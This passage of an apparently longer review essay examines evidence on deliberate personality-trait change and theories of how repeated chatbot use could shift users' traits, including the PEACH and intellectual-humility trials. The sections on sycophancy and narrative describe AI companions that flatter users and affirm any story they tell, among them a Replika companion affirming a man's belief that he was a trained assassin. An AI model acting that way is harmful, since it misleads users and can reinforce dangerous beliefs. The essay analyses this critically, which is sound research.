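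Teenagers who tried to change a trait achieved much less. Bleckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Volitional Personality Change in Adolescence*, guided 245 German adolescents, aged almost 16 on average, through a reflection on extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Each chose one aspect of their personality to change, and most wanted to be more confident, sociable or composed. They reported on their efforts for 14 days and rated their traits over two months. Few of the traits changed significantly. Those who started out more confident and composed felt that their efforts had gone better, so the teenagers with the most to gain may have found it hardest. They had one guided reflection and two weeks of effort, far less than eight weeks of training or a semester of challenges, and the result fits the view that people need sustained practice as well as intention to change a trait.

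### New behaviour or a new self-description

Nearly all of these gains are in self-concept, which can change when the trait does not. Someone who has spent eight weeks learning about emotional stability may simply have started to notice calm moments they used to overlook. *Effects of Reflective Processes on Social–Emotional Trait Development in Adulthood* reports that a single brief exercise in behaving differently changed how people rated their traits. One exercise is unlikely to have changed a lasting pattern of behaviour.

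The gains could also be demand effects, but Hudson and colleagues' results are hard to explain this way. Students who completed agreeableness challenges did not gain significantly more agreeableness than other students, and those who completed openness challenges reported becoming slightly less open. Participants who were just being polite should have reported gains on those traits too. The conscientiousness trial is weaker evidence against demand effects. Jaworski and colleagues found no effect on neuroticism, depression or anxiety, and take this as a sign that the programme acted specifically on conscientiousness. But the coaches had taught participants about conscientiousness, so a demand effect would probably have been confined to that trait too.

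Implicit tests are a stricter check, and their results conflict. In Heidelberg, implicit extraversion rose but implicit emotional stability did not, even though emotional stability rose far more on the questionnaire. In a post accompanying the paper, the team considered whether implicit self-concepts are slower to change, but noted that the rise in implicit extraversion counts against this. The implicit test of emotional stability was also less reliable than the one for extraversion, which makes a small change harder to detect. By contrast, *Effects of a theory-based smartphone intervention to decrease neuroticism* reports on a larger trial, in which 426 people followed one of several six-week digital programmes. Their neuroticism fell by 0.18 to 0.38 standard deviations across questionnaires and implicit measures.

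A positive result on an implicit test is unlikely to come from participants answering to please the researchers. But the test still measures how people think of themselves, so the result does not show that they behave differently.

Reports of daily behaviour measure a trait more directly. Hudson and Fraley found that people who wanted to change a trait also reported more of the matching behaviour from day to day. In Heidelberg, participants rated every week how relaxed and how talkative they had been, and both ratings rose. Those who reported becoming more relaxed also gained more in self-rated emotional stability, as expected if repeated states build up into a trait. But those who reported becoming more talkative were no more likely than the others to conclude that they had become more extraverted. These are still self-reports, though people can more easily remember whether they were stressed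 last week than judge what kind of person they are.

Ratings by other people would be more convincing, but they are scarce, and those in the smartphone coaching trial mostly showed no significant change. The protocol for the neuroticism trial, *A Smartphone-Based Intervention to Decrease Neuroticism*, includes ratings by peers and a seven-week follow-up. In *Volitional Personality Development*, a 2026 review, Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues list ratings by other people and behavioural measures among the priorities for future research. They also call for active control groups, whose members do something equally absorbing that should not affect the trait. Comparing a trained group with people on a waiting list exaggerates the benefit, because those on the list know they have had no training and have no reason to report progress.

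Later events in people's lives are another kind of evidence. Roberts cites a 2009 study by Tang and colleagues in which changes in neuroticism explained why some people treated for depression did not relapse. If therapy had changed only how people answered questionnaires, it would be unlikely to protect them from depression. Together with the follow-ups that lasted more than a year, this makes a reasonable case that therapy lowers neuroticism itself. The case is much weaker for short programmes and for other traits. Short programmes change how people see themselves, and probably some of what they do from week to week, but it is still uncertain whether they change the trait.

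### Consent, choice and practice

Participants in these programmes knew that the aim was to change them and had agreed to it. Most also chose the trait and the direction of change, or joined a programme that advertised both. Therapy is the exception, since patients agreed to treatment for a problem and the change in traits came with it. Asselmann and colleagues warn of possible harm and pressure to conform even in programmes that people choose.

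The direction of change was nearly always the one that participants and the people around them would favour. Researchers have good reasons not to run trials meant to make people more neurotic or less conscientious, so we can't tell from this evidence whether people would change as easily in a direction they did not want, or how much of the effect depends on wanting it. People's belief in their ability to change seems to matter. *Self-Efficacy Predicts Differential Neuroticism Change in a Smartphone-Based Intervention* reports that participants with more confidence in their own abilities improved more, and were still ahead two months later.

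Participants in the programmes also had tasks to do between sessions. Nora would have had to introduce herself to strangers, and a conscientiousness trainee had to read a book at a set time every weekday evening. If this kind of practice is what changes a trait, the effect of an AI system should depend largely on what its users do when they are not talking to it. An AI system can assign such tasks and ask about them afterwards as easily as a person can, and Jaworski and colleagues plan to study whether AI could replace the telephone coach.

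## Trials of trait change coached by a chatbot

The best evidence that a chatbot can help people change a Big Five trait still comes from a trial of PEACH (short for "personality coach"), a smartphone app from a team in Zurich in which a chatbot acts as the coach. Stieger, Nißen and colleagues published the plan for the trial in *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (2018), four years before ChatGPT came out. Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues reported the results for 1,523 adults in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (2021), and Olaru and colleagues later analysed the same data in more detail.

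### Three months with PEACH

The researchers recruited German-speaking adults, mainly through university mailings and social media. They excluded anyone who was in therapy or scored above a cut-off for depression or other symptoms, so the trial left out people who might be especially drawn to an AI companion.

Participants filled in the same 60-item questionnaire as Nora, saw their results and picked one of nine goals: more or less of any Big Five trait, except more neuroticism, which the researchers excluded on ethical grounds. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024) reports that 26.7% chose less neuroticism, 26.1% more conscientiousness and 24.6% more extraversion. The remaining 23% chose one of the other six goals.

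Suppose Omar wants to become more conscientious. Every Sunday the chatbot offers him three tasks, such as tidying part of his flat every day, and he picks one for the week. He also writes an if-then plan, such as "If I have no meetings before one o'clock, I will go to the gym." Each morning, at a time he has chosen, the chatbot sends him a short film or a research finding about personality. Each evening it asks him to reflect on his day and report whether he had a chance to carry out his plan and, if so, whether he did.

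The weeks also have themes. In the first, Omar tells up to three friends or relatives what he is trying to change. In the fifth, he watches people who already behave as he would like to and tries to copy them. In the ninth, he imagines his future as the person he wants to be. A dashboard shows him how far he has moved towards his goal. He earns credits for talking to the chatbot and filling in questionnaires, and can exchange them for tickets in a cash lottery. The coaching lasts ten weeks, with a week of intensive measurement before and after, so the whole programme takes about three months.

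PEACH followed a script. Omar would mostly have chosen from ready-made answers, typing his own only when he had to, such as when he wrote his plan. The chatbot couldn't follow him onto another subject, and any flattery would have been written in advance. In this respect, PEACH was closer to the weekly challenges that Hudson and colleagues gave their students than to a conversation with an AI companion.

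### What participants and their friends reported

Over the three months, participants who wanted to increase a trait rose on it by 0.52 standard deviations, and those who wanted to decrease one fell by 0.58. *Intervention-related correlated change between personality traits and self-esteem* (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024) reports the three most popular goals separately. Among the people who chose each goal, neuroticism fell by 0.54, and extraversion and conscientiousness each rose by 0.58.

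These are large changes for three months. At the usual pace of about 0.02 standard deviations a year, a change of 0.58 would take nearly thirty years. On Nora's extraversion questionnaire, a change that size would mean raising five of her twelve answers by one step, which would raise her score by about 0.4 points. That is well short of the 0.75 points she would need for a reliable change.

More than half of the people who wanted less of a trait chose neuroticism. The 0.58 figure therefore provides little evidence about whether a chatbot could make people less agreeable or less conscientious, although a few participants wanted this. Of the 874 participants who completed at least one weekly questionnaire, 57 wanted to become less agreeable.

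The trial also asked participants to have at least three friends, relatives or partners rate them. These observers reported a statistically significant rise of 0.35 standard deviations in participants who wanted more of a trait, and a non-significant fall of 0.22 in those who wanted less of one. This difference may be partly because worry is harder for others to see than sociability.

The 0.35 is the trial's strongest sign that something changed beyond participants' views of themselves. However, many observers probably knew what change to look for. The first week's task was to tell friends or relatives about the goal and keep them informed, and the observers came from the same circle. If Omar's sister knows he is trying to become more organised, she may pay more attention to his tidy desk. Observers who had not been told would have provided a better test, but telling people was part of the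 treatment.

Both participants and observers still reported the changes three months after the coaching ended. Allemand and colleagues also describe a one-year follow-up, in which the gains in extraversion and conscientiousness had held and neuroticism had fallen further. By then the people still answering were more conscientious, agreeable and open, and less neurotic, than those who had stopped. The coaching may also have worked best for them.

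Olaru and colleagues found that only 552 of the 1,523 participants (36.2%) filled in the questionnaire at the end of the coaching. Those who did had started out slightly more conscientious, as rated by both themselves and their observers. If the participants who dropped out did not change at all, the average change among everyone who began would be only about 0.2 standard deviations. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since some of them may have benefited but not answered. But an app would also lose users in ordinary use, so its effect there may be closer to 0.2.

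### A control group that waited only a month

A computer randomly assigned participants either to start the coaching at once or to wait four weeks. Those who waited filled in the same weekly questionnaires and then received the same coaching. Over those four weeks, people who were coached changed more than people who were waiting. After that everyone had access to the chatbot, so there was no untreated group of people who wanted to change to compare them with at three or six months.

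Participants who wanted to be more conscientious began about 1.2 standard deviations below the others on that trait, so some regression to the mean was likely, and it should have appeared within four weeks. But the people on the waiting list did not move towards their goals at all, which suggests that regression to the mean explains little of the change.

A month is too short to rule out slower changes that would have happened without the app. Someone who downloads a personality coach during a bad term may feel better by the end of the next one even without using it. More than half of the participants with the three main goals were students, and Anglin and colleagues found that students' trait scores can shift within a semester. Comparisons with a waiting list also tend to exaggerate benefits, and this one may too, especially if people on the list put off trying to change until their coaching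 started.

*Becoming more conscientious or more open to experience* (Stieger, Wepfer and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the same group, tested two weeks of text-message coaching in two studies with 255 people. Some had chosen to work on self-discipline, a part of conscientiousness, and others on openness to action, a willingness to try new things. Each group gained more on its own trait than the other group did, and the gains were still there six weeks later. This is slight evidence against a good term or a general lift in mood as the explanation, because either should have affected both groups alike.

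However, participants had picked their own group and knew which trait they were supposed to improve. A demand effect would have produced the same pattern. Together, the two trials suggest that the coaching raised participants' self-ratings on the traits they chose, but nobody knows how much of the change after three months was due to PEACH.

### Which parts of a trait moved

The questionnaire divides each Big Five trait into three narrower ones, called facets. Sociability accounted for most of the change in extraversion, and Olaru and colleagues also found uneven changes across the facets of the other two traits. The table shows changes in people's ratings of themselves, in standard deviations from the start of the trial. Each figure applies to the people who had chosen that trait.

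| Chosen goal | Facet | End of coaching | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More extraversion | Sociability | +0.89 | +1.00 |
| | Assertiveness | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.15 (not significant) |
| | Energy | +0.20 (not significant) | +0.17 (not significant) |
| More conscientiousness | Productiveness | +0.64 | +0.93 |
| | Organisation | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| | Responsibility | −0.09 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |
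| Less neuroticism | Anxiety | −0.57 | −0.89 |
| | Depression | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| | Emotional volatility | −0.36 | −0.39 |

Several of the changes grew after the coaching ended. If participants had merely wanted to please the researchers, the effect would probably have faded once the chatbot stopped messaging them.

The facets that changed most were largely the ones people most want to change. Olaru and colleagues cite a study in which people who could name only three goals preferred sociability to assertiveness or energy, and productiveness to organisation or responsibility. Olaru and colleagues suggest that participants put more effort into the facets they cared about. This is plausible, but wishful answers could also make those facets appear to change most.

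On individual questions, people in the neuroticism group became more likely to say that they stayed optimistic after a setback and felt comfortable with themselves, but their answers about feeling sad or depressed did not change significantly. They may have learned to cope better with the same moods, or they may only have come to think better of themselves. In the extraversion group, agreement with "Has an assertive personality" rose by 0.37 points on the five-point scale, but answers to the three other questions about assertiveness did not change. People who had become more assertive should have changed those answers too, so it seems more likely that the group began to see themselves as assertive than that they began to behave differently.

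Observers, by contrast, rated people in the extraversion group 0.40 standard deviations higher on assertiveness three months after the coaching, but reported no significant change in sociability. If they had only been repeating what their friends had told them, they should have reported more sociability. However, one such result could easily occur by chance across nine facets and two occasions, so it is weak independent evidence of change.

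Allemand and colleagues found that self-esteem rose among people who wanted to be less neurotic or more extraverted, and that changes in self-esteem and in traits were strongly associated in all three groups. Becoming calmer may well raise self-esteem, but people whose self-esteem has risen could also rate themselves more favourably on most questions about their personality. A correlation between the two changes can't show which came first.

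### Strengths, insight and practice

PEACH combined several methods because its designers believed that people change by drawing on their strengths, gaining insight into themselves and practising new behaviour. Allemand and colleagues tested this with data from 679 participants. Each week, participants rated how they had behaved and felt over the past seven days. They also answered nine questions about how far they had used their strengths, understood themselves better and practised something new.

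Over eleven weeks, the ratings of behaviour and feeling rose on the five-point scale by 0.54 points for people working on emotional stability, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.30 for extraversion. Only 3.5% to 10.7% of people, depending on the goal, moved away from their goal.

The three routes were almost impossible to tell apart. Participants' answers about strengths, insight and practice correlated at about .9, so someone who reported a good week on one nearly always reported a good week on the others. The app used all three methods at once, and participants may not have been able to say which one had helped. Allemand and colleagues therefore combined the answers into a single measure for most of their analysis.

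In weeks when participants scored higher than usual on this measure, they also reported more of the behaviour they were aiming for (r = .22). When the researchers analysed the three parts separately, insight had the weakest link (.15), compared with .27 for practice and .28 for strengths. This hints that conversations that only help people understand themselves may change them less than conversations that prompt them to act, but the three measures overlap too much to support a firmer conclusion.

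Participants tended to be slightly more extraverted in the week after an unusually good one for insight, strengths and practice. The coefficient was .11 for extraversion and .07 across all three goals. A more extraverted week did not predict more insight or practice afterwards. This order is what one would expect if the coaching drove the changes in behaviour. However, when Allemand and colleagues analysed the conscientiousness group separately, the effect was too small to tell from zero. The researchers had not registered the analysis in advance, and all the ratings came from the participants.

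### Coaching by language models

Newer chatbots run on language models, which compose each reply instead of following a script. No published randomized trial appears to have tested a language model that coaches people towards a change in a Big Five trait. In a randomized trial of 517 people, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) tested Leon, a career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, but the outcome was progress towards career goals.

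The Leon study's design would suit a trial of trait change very well. One group talked to the chatbot Leon, another answered a written questionnaire on nearly the same topics, and a third received no support. Comparing the first two groups shows what the conversation adds to simply thinking about the questions. PEACH had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so its results don't show that talking to one made any difference.

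The closest trial with a language model concerns intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong and open to revision. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to raise it in a single conversation. Intellectual humility is not a Big Five trait, and it was only weakly related to openness (.28) and agreeableness (.21) among their participants, but psychologists usually treat it as a stable trait. Neither a five-week philosophy course nor a week-long philosophy camp had reliably raised it.

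Mahjabin and Baten recruited 400 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half talked for twelve minutes with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model instructed to promote intellectual humility. In the first four minutes, these participants learned about the idea and explained it in their own words. In the next four, they applied it to situations and examined their own responses. In the last four, they invented new examples or recalled some from their own lives, and explained why humility mattered in them.

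The model's replies were about 20 to 40 words long. Each one responded to what the participant had just written and ended with a single open Socratic question. If Nora described an argument with her brother about a news story, the model might ask what evidence would have changed her mind. Unlike PEACH, the model could build on anything she wrote.

The control group also spent twelve minutes with the same model, discussing health care or firefighters, or debating whether cats are better than dogs. This was a much better control than a waiting list because it ruled out any effect of merely talking to a chatbot for that long.

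Participants rated their humility on six questions with a seven-point scale. Scores rose by 0.26 points in the humility group and 0.07 in the control group, a difference of 0.19. Mahjabin and Baten report this as a moderate effect, with a Hedges' g (a close relative of Cohen's d) of 0.46. Like Jaworski and colleagues, they seem to have divided the difference by the spread of individual changes, about 0.4 points. Dividing it by the spread of participants' starting scores, 0.76 points, gives a small effect of about 0.25.

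Some people in the humility group also changed a lot and others hardly at all, so the correlation between scores before and after the conversation was lower in that group (.80) than in the control group (.90). Mahjabin and Baten take the .90 as a sign of how stable humility normally is. It seems to overstate that stability, since participants had answered the same six questions shortly before and could probably remember their answers.

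The reliable change index counted a gain as reliable if it was at least 0.78 points, equivalent to raising the answers to five of the six questions by one step each. In the humility group, 29 people (14.5%) had a reliable gain, compared with 9 (4.5%) in the control group. Reliable falls occurred in 1.0% of the humility group and 2.5% of the control group. The conversation therefore produced a reliable gain in about one in ten participants that they would not otherwise have shown.

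Among the people who answered again two weeks later, the difference between the groups was still 0.19 points. Complete data were available for 346 people. The trial was too small to rule out fading, because the margin of error allows for the loss of about half the effect.

A two-week follow-up can rule out a passing mood, but it can't show that a trait has changed permanently. People can easily remember a twelve-minute lesson for two weeks, and this lesson closely matched the questionnaire. The whole conversation was about the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views and willingness to revise beliefs. Participants then reported whether they agreed with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." The control group had debated about cats instead, so they had no comparable hint about the right answer.

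We should also be cautious because a twelve-minute lesson succeeded where a five-week course had failed. The course may have been badly designed, as Mahjabin and Baten suggest of earlier attempts in general. But if the lesson only taught people how to describe themselves, it would also raise their scores without making them quicker to admit a mistake in their next argument.

Mahjabin and Baten relied on self-reports because they think there is no good behavioural test of intellectual humility. Someone who stays polite in a disagreement may be humble or may just dislike conflict. This is a fair objection to any single test, but it applies less to ratings by friends or colleagues who have seen the person argue many times. Such ratings would have been a useful addition.

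### Changes that participants had not chosen

Everyone in PEACH wanted to change and had chosen the direction, but there are some signs that the coaching also had effects nobody had asked for. Olaru and colleagues found that, on seven of the nine facets, the answers of participants who were working on other traits had shifted in ways that a change in the facet as a whole could not explain. For example, people with other goals also came to feel more comfortable with themselves. Olaru and colleagues suggest that such shifts were side effects of the coaching, since everybody did similar exercises whatever their goal.

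This evidence is weak because no untreated group answered the questionnaire over the same three months, and because months of self-reflection could change how people understand the questions. Even if the side effects were real, most people would welcome feeling more comfortable with themselves.

Participants in the humility trial had agreed to take part in research but had not chosen humility as a goal. Their scores still rose, so people may not need to want a particular change in advance, at least for a small change in self-ratings. However, the model told them what intellectual humility was and asked them to practise it, so they could see the aim and decide whether to go along with it, whereas someone chatting to an AI companion about a bad day at work gets no such notice.

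The control group's conversations had nothing to do with humility, so they were closer to ordinary use. The group's scores rose by 0.07 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Talking to an AI could have caused the rise, but so could answering the same questions twice. The trial couldn't separate these explanations because it had no group that skipped the conversation. Mahjabin and Baten measured the Big Five only at the start, so they could not test whether either kind of conversation affected those traits.

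Given the PEACH results, a chatbot can probably help willing people change how they see themselves on a Big Five trait, and perhaps how they behave. But PEACH's designers wrote 108 tasks to move participants in the directions participants had chosen, and Mahjabin and Baten gave their model detailed instructions to teach humility. A chatbot that only keeps someone company has no such programme, so any effect on its user's traits would have to arise some other way.

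## Theories of how repeated conversation with an AI could change a trait

Traits last for years, so a theory of trait change that users didn't request has to explain how the effects of many conversations, each lasting minutes, could add up instead of wearing off. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) uses the term "longitudinal effects" for consequences of chatbot use that grow, or only appear, as the use continues. In *Processes of Personality Development in Adulthood*, Wrzus and Roberts (2017) had already described a general model of such build-up, developed without chatbots in mind. They called it TESSERA, after its four steps: triggering situations, expectancy, states and their expression, and reactions. They proposed that traits develop because people repeatedly go through short sequences of these steps.

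### One evening with a companion, repeated

Suppose Nora, who is shy, talks for half an hour every night to an AI companion that always answers warmly. Opening the app is the triggering situation. She expects a friendly reply, which she wouldn't expect from a stranger at a party, so she writes far more freely than she talks at work. During the conversation, her personality state is more extraverted than usual. The companion replies warmly, and her reaction is to feel good. The sequence repeats the next night, when she is a little more confident that the reply will be friendly.

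In TESSERA, the effect of a state depends on whether it is typical of the person. A quiet day at the office is normal for Nora and helps keep her as she is, while an unusually talkative evening pushes her towards change. *Effects of Reflective Processes on Social–Emotional Trait Development in Adulthood* gives the similar example of a reserved person who acts more extraverted than usual, gets positive feedback and may gradually become more extraverted.

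Repeated conversation can cause lasting change through two kinds of process. Associative processes, such as habit formation and learning from rewards, need no deliberate thought. After enough pleasant evenings chatting with an AI, Nora might start typing about her day as soon as she sits down. In reflective processes, she notices what she has been doing and draws a conclusion about what she is like. Associative processes mainly change the implicit self-concept, which the Heidelberg trial measured with a word-sorting test, while reflective processes mainly change the explicit self-concept, which questionnaires measure.

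Nora's reflections may well not change her self-concept. The paper on reflective processes describes an anxious employee who copes better with stress after a workshop. An employee who credits their own ability for this may come to see themselves as calmer, but one who credits a supportive colleague probably won't. The companion is easy to talk to, which gives Nora an obvious outside explanation for her talkative evenings.

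The companion's constant warmth is another difficulty. If it answers warmly whether Nora is lively or sullen, its replies reward her for opening the app rather than for being outgoing. She would most likely learn a habit of talking to the companion. To become more extraverted, she would have to expect friendly answers from people too, and start conversations at work as a result.

Some evidence suggests that repeated behaviour shapes traits. In studies that the paper on reflective processes cites, frequent social behaviour predicted later gains in extraversion, and empathic behaviour predicted gains in agreeableness. The evidence about reflection is less consistent. In one of those studies, people who acted conscientiously and thought more about it became more conscientious, but reflection made no such difference for the other four traits. In the paper's own six-month study of 615 adults,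 how often people compared themselves with others or with their past selves predicted changes in self-rated emotional stability but not in extraversion.

TESSERA does not require anyone to want the change. *Being nice, outgoing, curious, organized, and calm* uses it to explain how bullying at work might alter victims' traits, and *Longitudinal Associations between Sensation Seeking and Its Components and Alcohol Use* uses it to explain how drinking might make young men seek more thrills. But the model is flexible enough to fit a rise, a fall or no change in a trait, so it predicts little about AI until someone specifies what users do and what they get in return.

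### Taking on the system's traits

Users may come to resemble the system they talk to. Li and colleagues found that users' self-ratings moved towards the traits a chatbot displayed after a single conversation (self-concept alignment). If each conversation caused a small lasting shift and the system displayed the same traits every time, the shifts could add up.

The direction of change would then depend on the chatbot's personality profile. *Chameleon LLMs* (Xing, Niu and Srivastava, 2025) cites research in which language models favoured socially acceptable ideals. A typical chatbot should therefore come across as friendly, organised and calm, and most users would drift towards those traits. Users who started furthest from the profile would have the most room to change, though regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern.

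Ozturkcan, Toral-Manson and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper in *AI & Society* that people gradually adjust themselves to what a machine can easily process, a result they call "robotoid humanness". In their account, the system adapts to the user, the user mirrors the system, and after many repetitions the user internalises the exchange. In the Nautilus article *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026), Toral-Manson expects the effect mainly in people who talk to a chatbot every night about their day, and much less in someone who asks it twenty questions about train times.

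The paper behind the University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* is entirely theoretical, as Nield (2026) points out in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*. The university nevertheless presents the effect as something the research "has found". As early signs of it, Toral-Manson cites people changing how they speak to voice assistants and writing job applications for the software that screens them. In both cases people are adjusting to one audience, and someone who speaks slowly and clearly to a voice assistant presumably doesn't speak that way to friends.

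The team suggests testing whether people express themselves more clearly, consistently and predictably over repeated conversations with AI. These qualities are not Big Five traits, but if a trait is the long-run distribution of a person's states, a more predictable Nora would have a narrower distribution, perhaps with the same average. In that case, her questionnaire score would not change, and only repeated ratings of how she acted during the day could reveal the difference.

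Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that language models could make whole populations write and think more alike. A language model learns to predict the next word, so it favours common phrasings and views over rare ones. Training it to give answers that people prefer reduces the variety further. Millions of people then write and think with the help of the same few models and adopt some of the models' phrasings and views. Since developers also train new models partly on text that older models produced, the variety could shrink with each generation of models.

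Most of the evidence that AI makes people more alike concerns what they write with its help. Indian participants who used AI to write about topics such as food wrote essays more like Americans'. People who used ChatGPT to look for ideas came up with more of them, but the ideas were more alike. On Reddit, the use of language models was associated with more uniform posts that contained fewer clues to their writers' personalities.

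The Reddit result doesn't establish that anyone's personality changed. If Priya asks a chatbot to polish a post, the post reveals less about her, but her personality is the same. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks studies that follow people over time. If their argument applies to traits, people's scores should move closer together, as in the example where Nora and Priya each moved halfway towards Omar.

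### Telling one's story to a chatbot

People work out who they are partly by talking about themselves, and a chatbot can take part. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, gives the example of telling Claude about a difficult day at work. If Claude replies that it was brave to have an uncomfortable conversation, the user may adopt a view of the event that they would not have reached alone. Friends and relatives can influence people's views of themselves in the same way, but they know the person. Osler's sister would accept a story in which Osler is a bossy older sister, but might question one in which Osler is the quiet sister.

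Osler worries about two opposite problems. Users may defer to the chatbot, because they talk to it almost as they would to a person while trusting it as an impartial machine. The story they tell about themselves would then move towards the chatbot's assumptions, including any stereotypes in its training data. Or users may have too much control, since a chatbot that tends to agree will confirm almost any story they prefer. Osler's extreme case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who was arrested in 2021 over a plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. His companion on the app Replika had affirmed his belief that he was a trained assassin. Chail was later diagnosed with psychosis, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary users.

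Chatbots can also make it harder for users to change their story about themselves, because many now store what users tell them and draw on it in later conversations. If Nora once wrote that she was hopeless with people, the companion might go on suggesting quiet evenings in, long after she could have outgrown the description. Osler makes a similar point about digital records in general, arguing that someone with years of diaries about being depressed might struggle to form a new story about being happy.

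This route first changes Nora's explicit self-concept, and it changes the trait only if her new story about herself also changes what she does. If she decides that she is brave and starts to speak up in meetings, her colleagues should eventually notice.

### Approval

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, could also affect people who never discuss what they are like. In TESSERA, it acts on the last step, the reaction. According to Nautilus, Ozturkcan and colleagues contrast human feedback, which is varied and open to dispute, with algorithmic feedback, which is "engineered to converge". The University of Birmingham says that users may come to depend on machines for their sense of worth, with repeated approval raising their confidence and negative cues lowering their self-esteem.

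Approval from an AI companion should raise self-rated emotional stability, at least at first, since self-esteem and trait scores changed together in the PEACH trial. It is less clear whether the gain would last, because a colleague's criticism may undo confidence that comes from a companion.

An AI companion that approves of whatever a user does cannot teach a particular new behaviour, but it can remove a reason to change. If Omar cancels on a friend at the last minute, the friend's annoyance may make him more considerate next time. A companion that assures him he was right to put himself first weakens that lesson. If people mature because of what others expect of them, heavy use of a sycophantic companion in early adulthood could slow the usual rise in agreeableness and conscientiousness. Such users' personalities might look stable over a few years, so researchers would see the effect only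 by comparing them with peers who had matured in the meantime.

### Less practice with people

Some effects could come from the activities that AI use replaces. In *How Human Personality Will Change With the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Mayer (2025) draws on research into earlier technologies, people's use of AI, the self-concept, and the use and disuse of mental skills. Mayer expects AI to change many areas of personality, from emotional responses to the self-concept. One concern is that people who rely on AI for companionship may have fewer experiences with other people. In a University of New Hampshire interview, *What Should Users Make of New Google AI Tool?* (2026), Mayer describes asking an AI for holiday ideas and then asking a fellow gym member the same question. Mayer enjoyed the second conversation and got more useful advice from it. Someone who asked only the AI would have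 missed that conversation.

In TESSERA's terms, Nora would meet fewer of the situations that call for sociable behaviour. *My new home*, a plan for a study of people who move into nursing homes, argues that traits can change through the shifts in roles, contacts and daily routines that follow an event, but not through the isolated event itself. A companion that takes up every evening changes the user's routine and perhaps their contacts. If traits change this way, such users should become less extraverted, mainly by becoming less sociable, and perhaps less agreeable, since being considerate also takes practice.

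All of this assumes that time with the companion replaces time with people. Follow-up studies of users have tried to measure whether it does. A shy person who would otherwise have spent the evening alone loses no social practice, and may even gain some. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) quotes one user who had practised better communication skills with chatbots, and another who thought chatbots changed nothing about a person and compared them to a video game.

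### Skills handed to the AI

Mayer also expects that some people who rely on AI at work will produce better results while their own mental skills decline. In the UNH interview, Mayer extends this to anything people delegate, including reading, writing and personal planning.

Mayer's idea of personality is broader than the Big Five. Being able to plan a trip is a skill, while conscientiousness is the tendency to plan things, and someone can get out of practice at planning without becoming less conscientious. But the two may be connected. If Omar lets an AI run his calendar, he seldom has the experience of planning something, doing it on time and feeling pleased about it. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which people who used a language model early, while they were still looking for ideas, ended up less creative and less confident in their abilities. If that carried over to other work,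 people might also lose some of their curiosity, which is part of openness.

A person's scores for being organised on a questionnaire could easily rise while their own tendency to plan declined. With an AI running his calendar, Omar is never late, so he may rate himself as more organised. His friends might also rate him as more organised, since they see that he arrives on time and don't see the software. To detect the decline, researchers would have to observe how he managed without the AI.

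### Whether traits can change without effort

The intervention trials give good reason to doubt all of these routes. Even people who want to change a trait seem to need weeks of practice, so chatting should hardly change one as a by-product. On this view, the traits of people who use an AI companion would change only as they would have with ordinary ageing.

Therapy is the main counterexample to the idea that changing a trait takes deliberate effort, because patients' traits changed although most therapists weren't aiming at that. Victims of bullying can also become more neurotic without trying to. Effort may matter only because it is the usual way to get people to act out of character repeatedly. If so, anything else that did this would also work. Nora's talkative evenings are repeated, but they would also have to change how she spends time with other people.

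### Chatbots that drift towards their users

Designers of AI systems often rely on traits being stable. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) recommends the Big Five as a basis for tailoring a chatbot's language because these traits change little. It also calls for research on whether users and systems adapt to each other over longer conversations. A system that adapts to its user could keep the user's traits as they are.

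Xing and colleagues tested whether chatbots adapt in this way without being asked to. One language model, GPT-4o mini, played a user with an exaggerated personality, such as "Chronically Cynical". Another played a helper, for example in a technical support call, with no instructions about its personality. Each filled in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire before and after a 20-message conversation. The researchers ran 1,000 conversations with each of seven chatbot models.

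The chatbots' scores generally shifted towards the traits of the simulated users. The average correlation between a user's trait and the chatbot's shift on the same trait was .38 for agreeableness, .34 for conscientiousness, .31 for extraversion and .27 for imagination (which corresponds to openness), and it was weakest for emotional stability. The chatbots tended to become more agreeable with less emotionally stable users (a correlation of −.30). In longer conversations with one of the models, most of the shift came within the first few exchanges. GPT-4o mini adapted about as much when Xing and colleagues instructed it not to take on the user's personality.

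The simulated users did not drift towards the chatbots in return, but this is not evidence about people, because the researchers had given the model a personality to play. To see whether real users have the same effect on chatbots, Xing and colleagues showed GPT-4o mini 600 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, as if it had taken part in them. It again shifted towards the users, but less, and the users' traits were the model's own guesses. All these results come from questionnaires that chatbots filled in after being given the conversation, and nobody checked whether human readers would notice a change of personality. The models date from early 2025 or before.

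If companions adapt in the same way, users have less to imitate. Suppose a companion starts with an extraversion score of 4.0 and Nora, who scores 2.5, moves a tenth of the way towards it. She gains 0.15 points. If the companion first drops to 3.0 to be more like her, she gains only 0.05. Xing and colleagues warn of feedback loops in which a model reinforces extreme behaviour instead of moderating it. A gloomy user might then get a gloomy companion and stay gloomy, although the weak result for emotional stability suggests that an anxious user is more likely to get a soothing one.

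Sourati and colleagues' argument implies that models pull everyone towards one profile, so the spread of trait scores among heavy users should shrink. If each companion instead comes to resemble its own user, the spread should stay the same or grow.

### What each theory predicts

Few of these authors predict changes in particular Big Five traits, so most of the directions in the table are inferred from the mechanisms they describe. Several mechanisms could also operate at once. For example, a lively AI companion might raise Nora's self-rated extraversion while fewer evenings with friends lowered it, so her score would barely change.

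| Theory | Predicted change in trait scores | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
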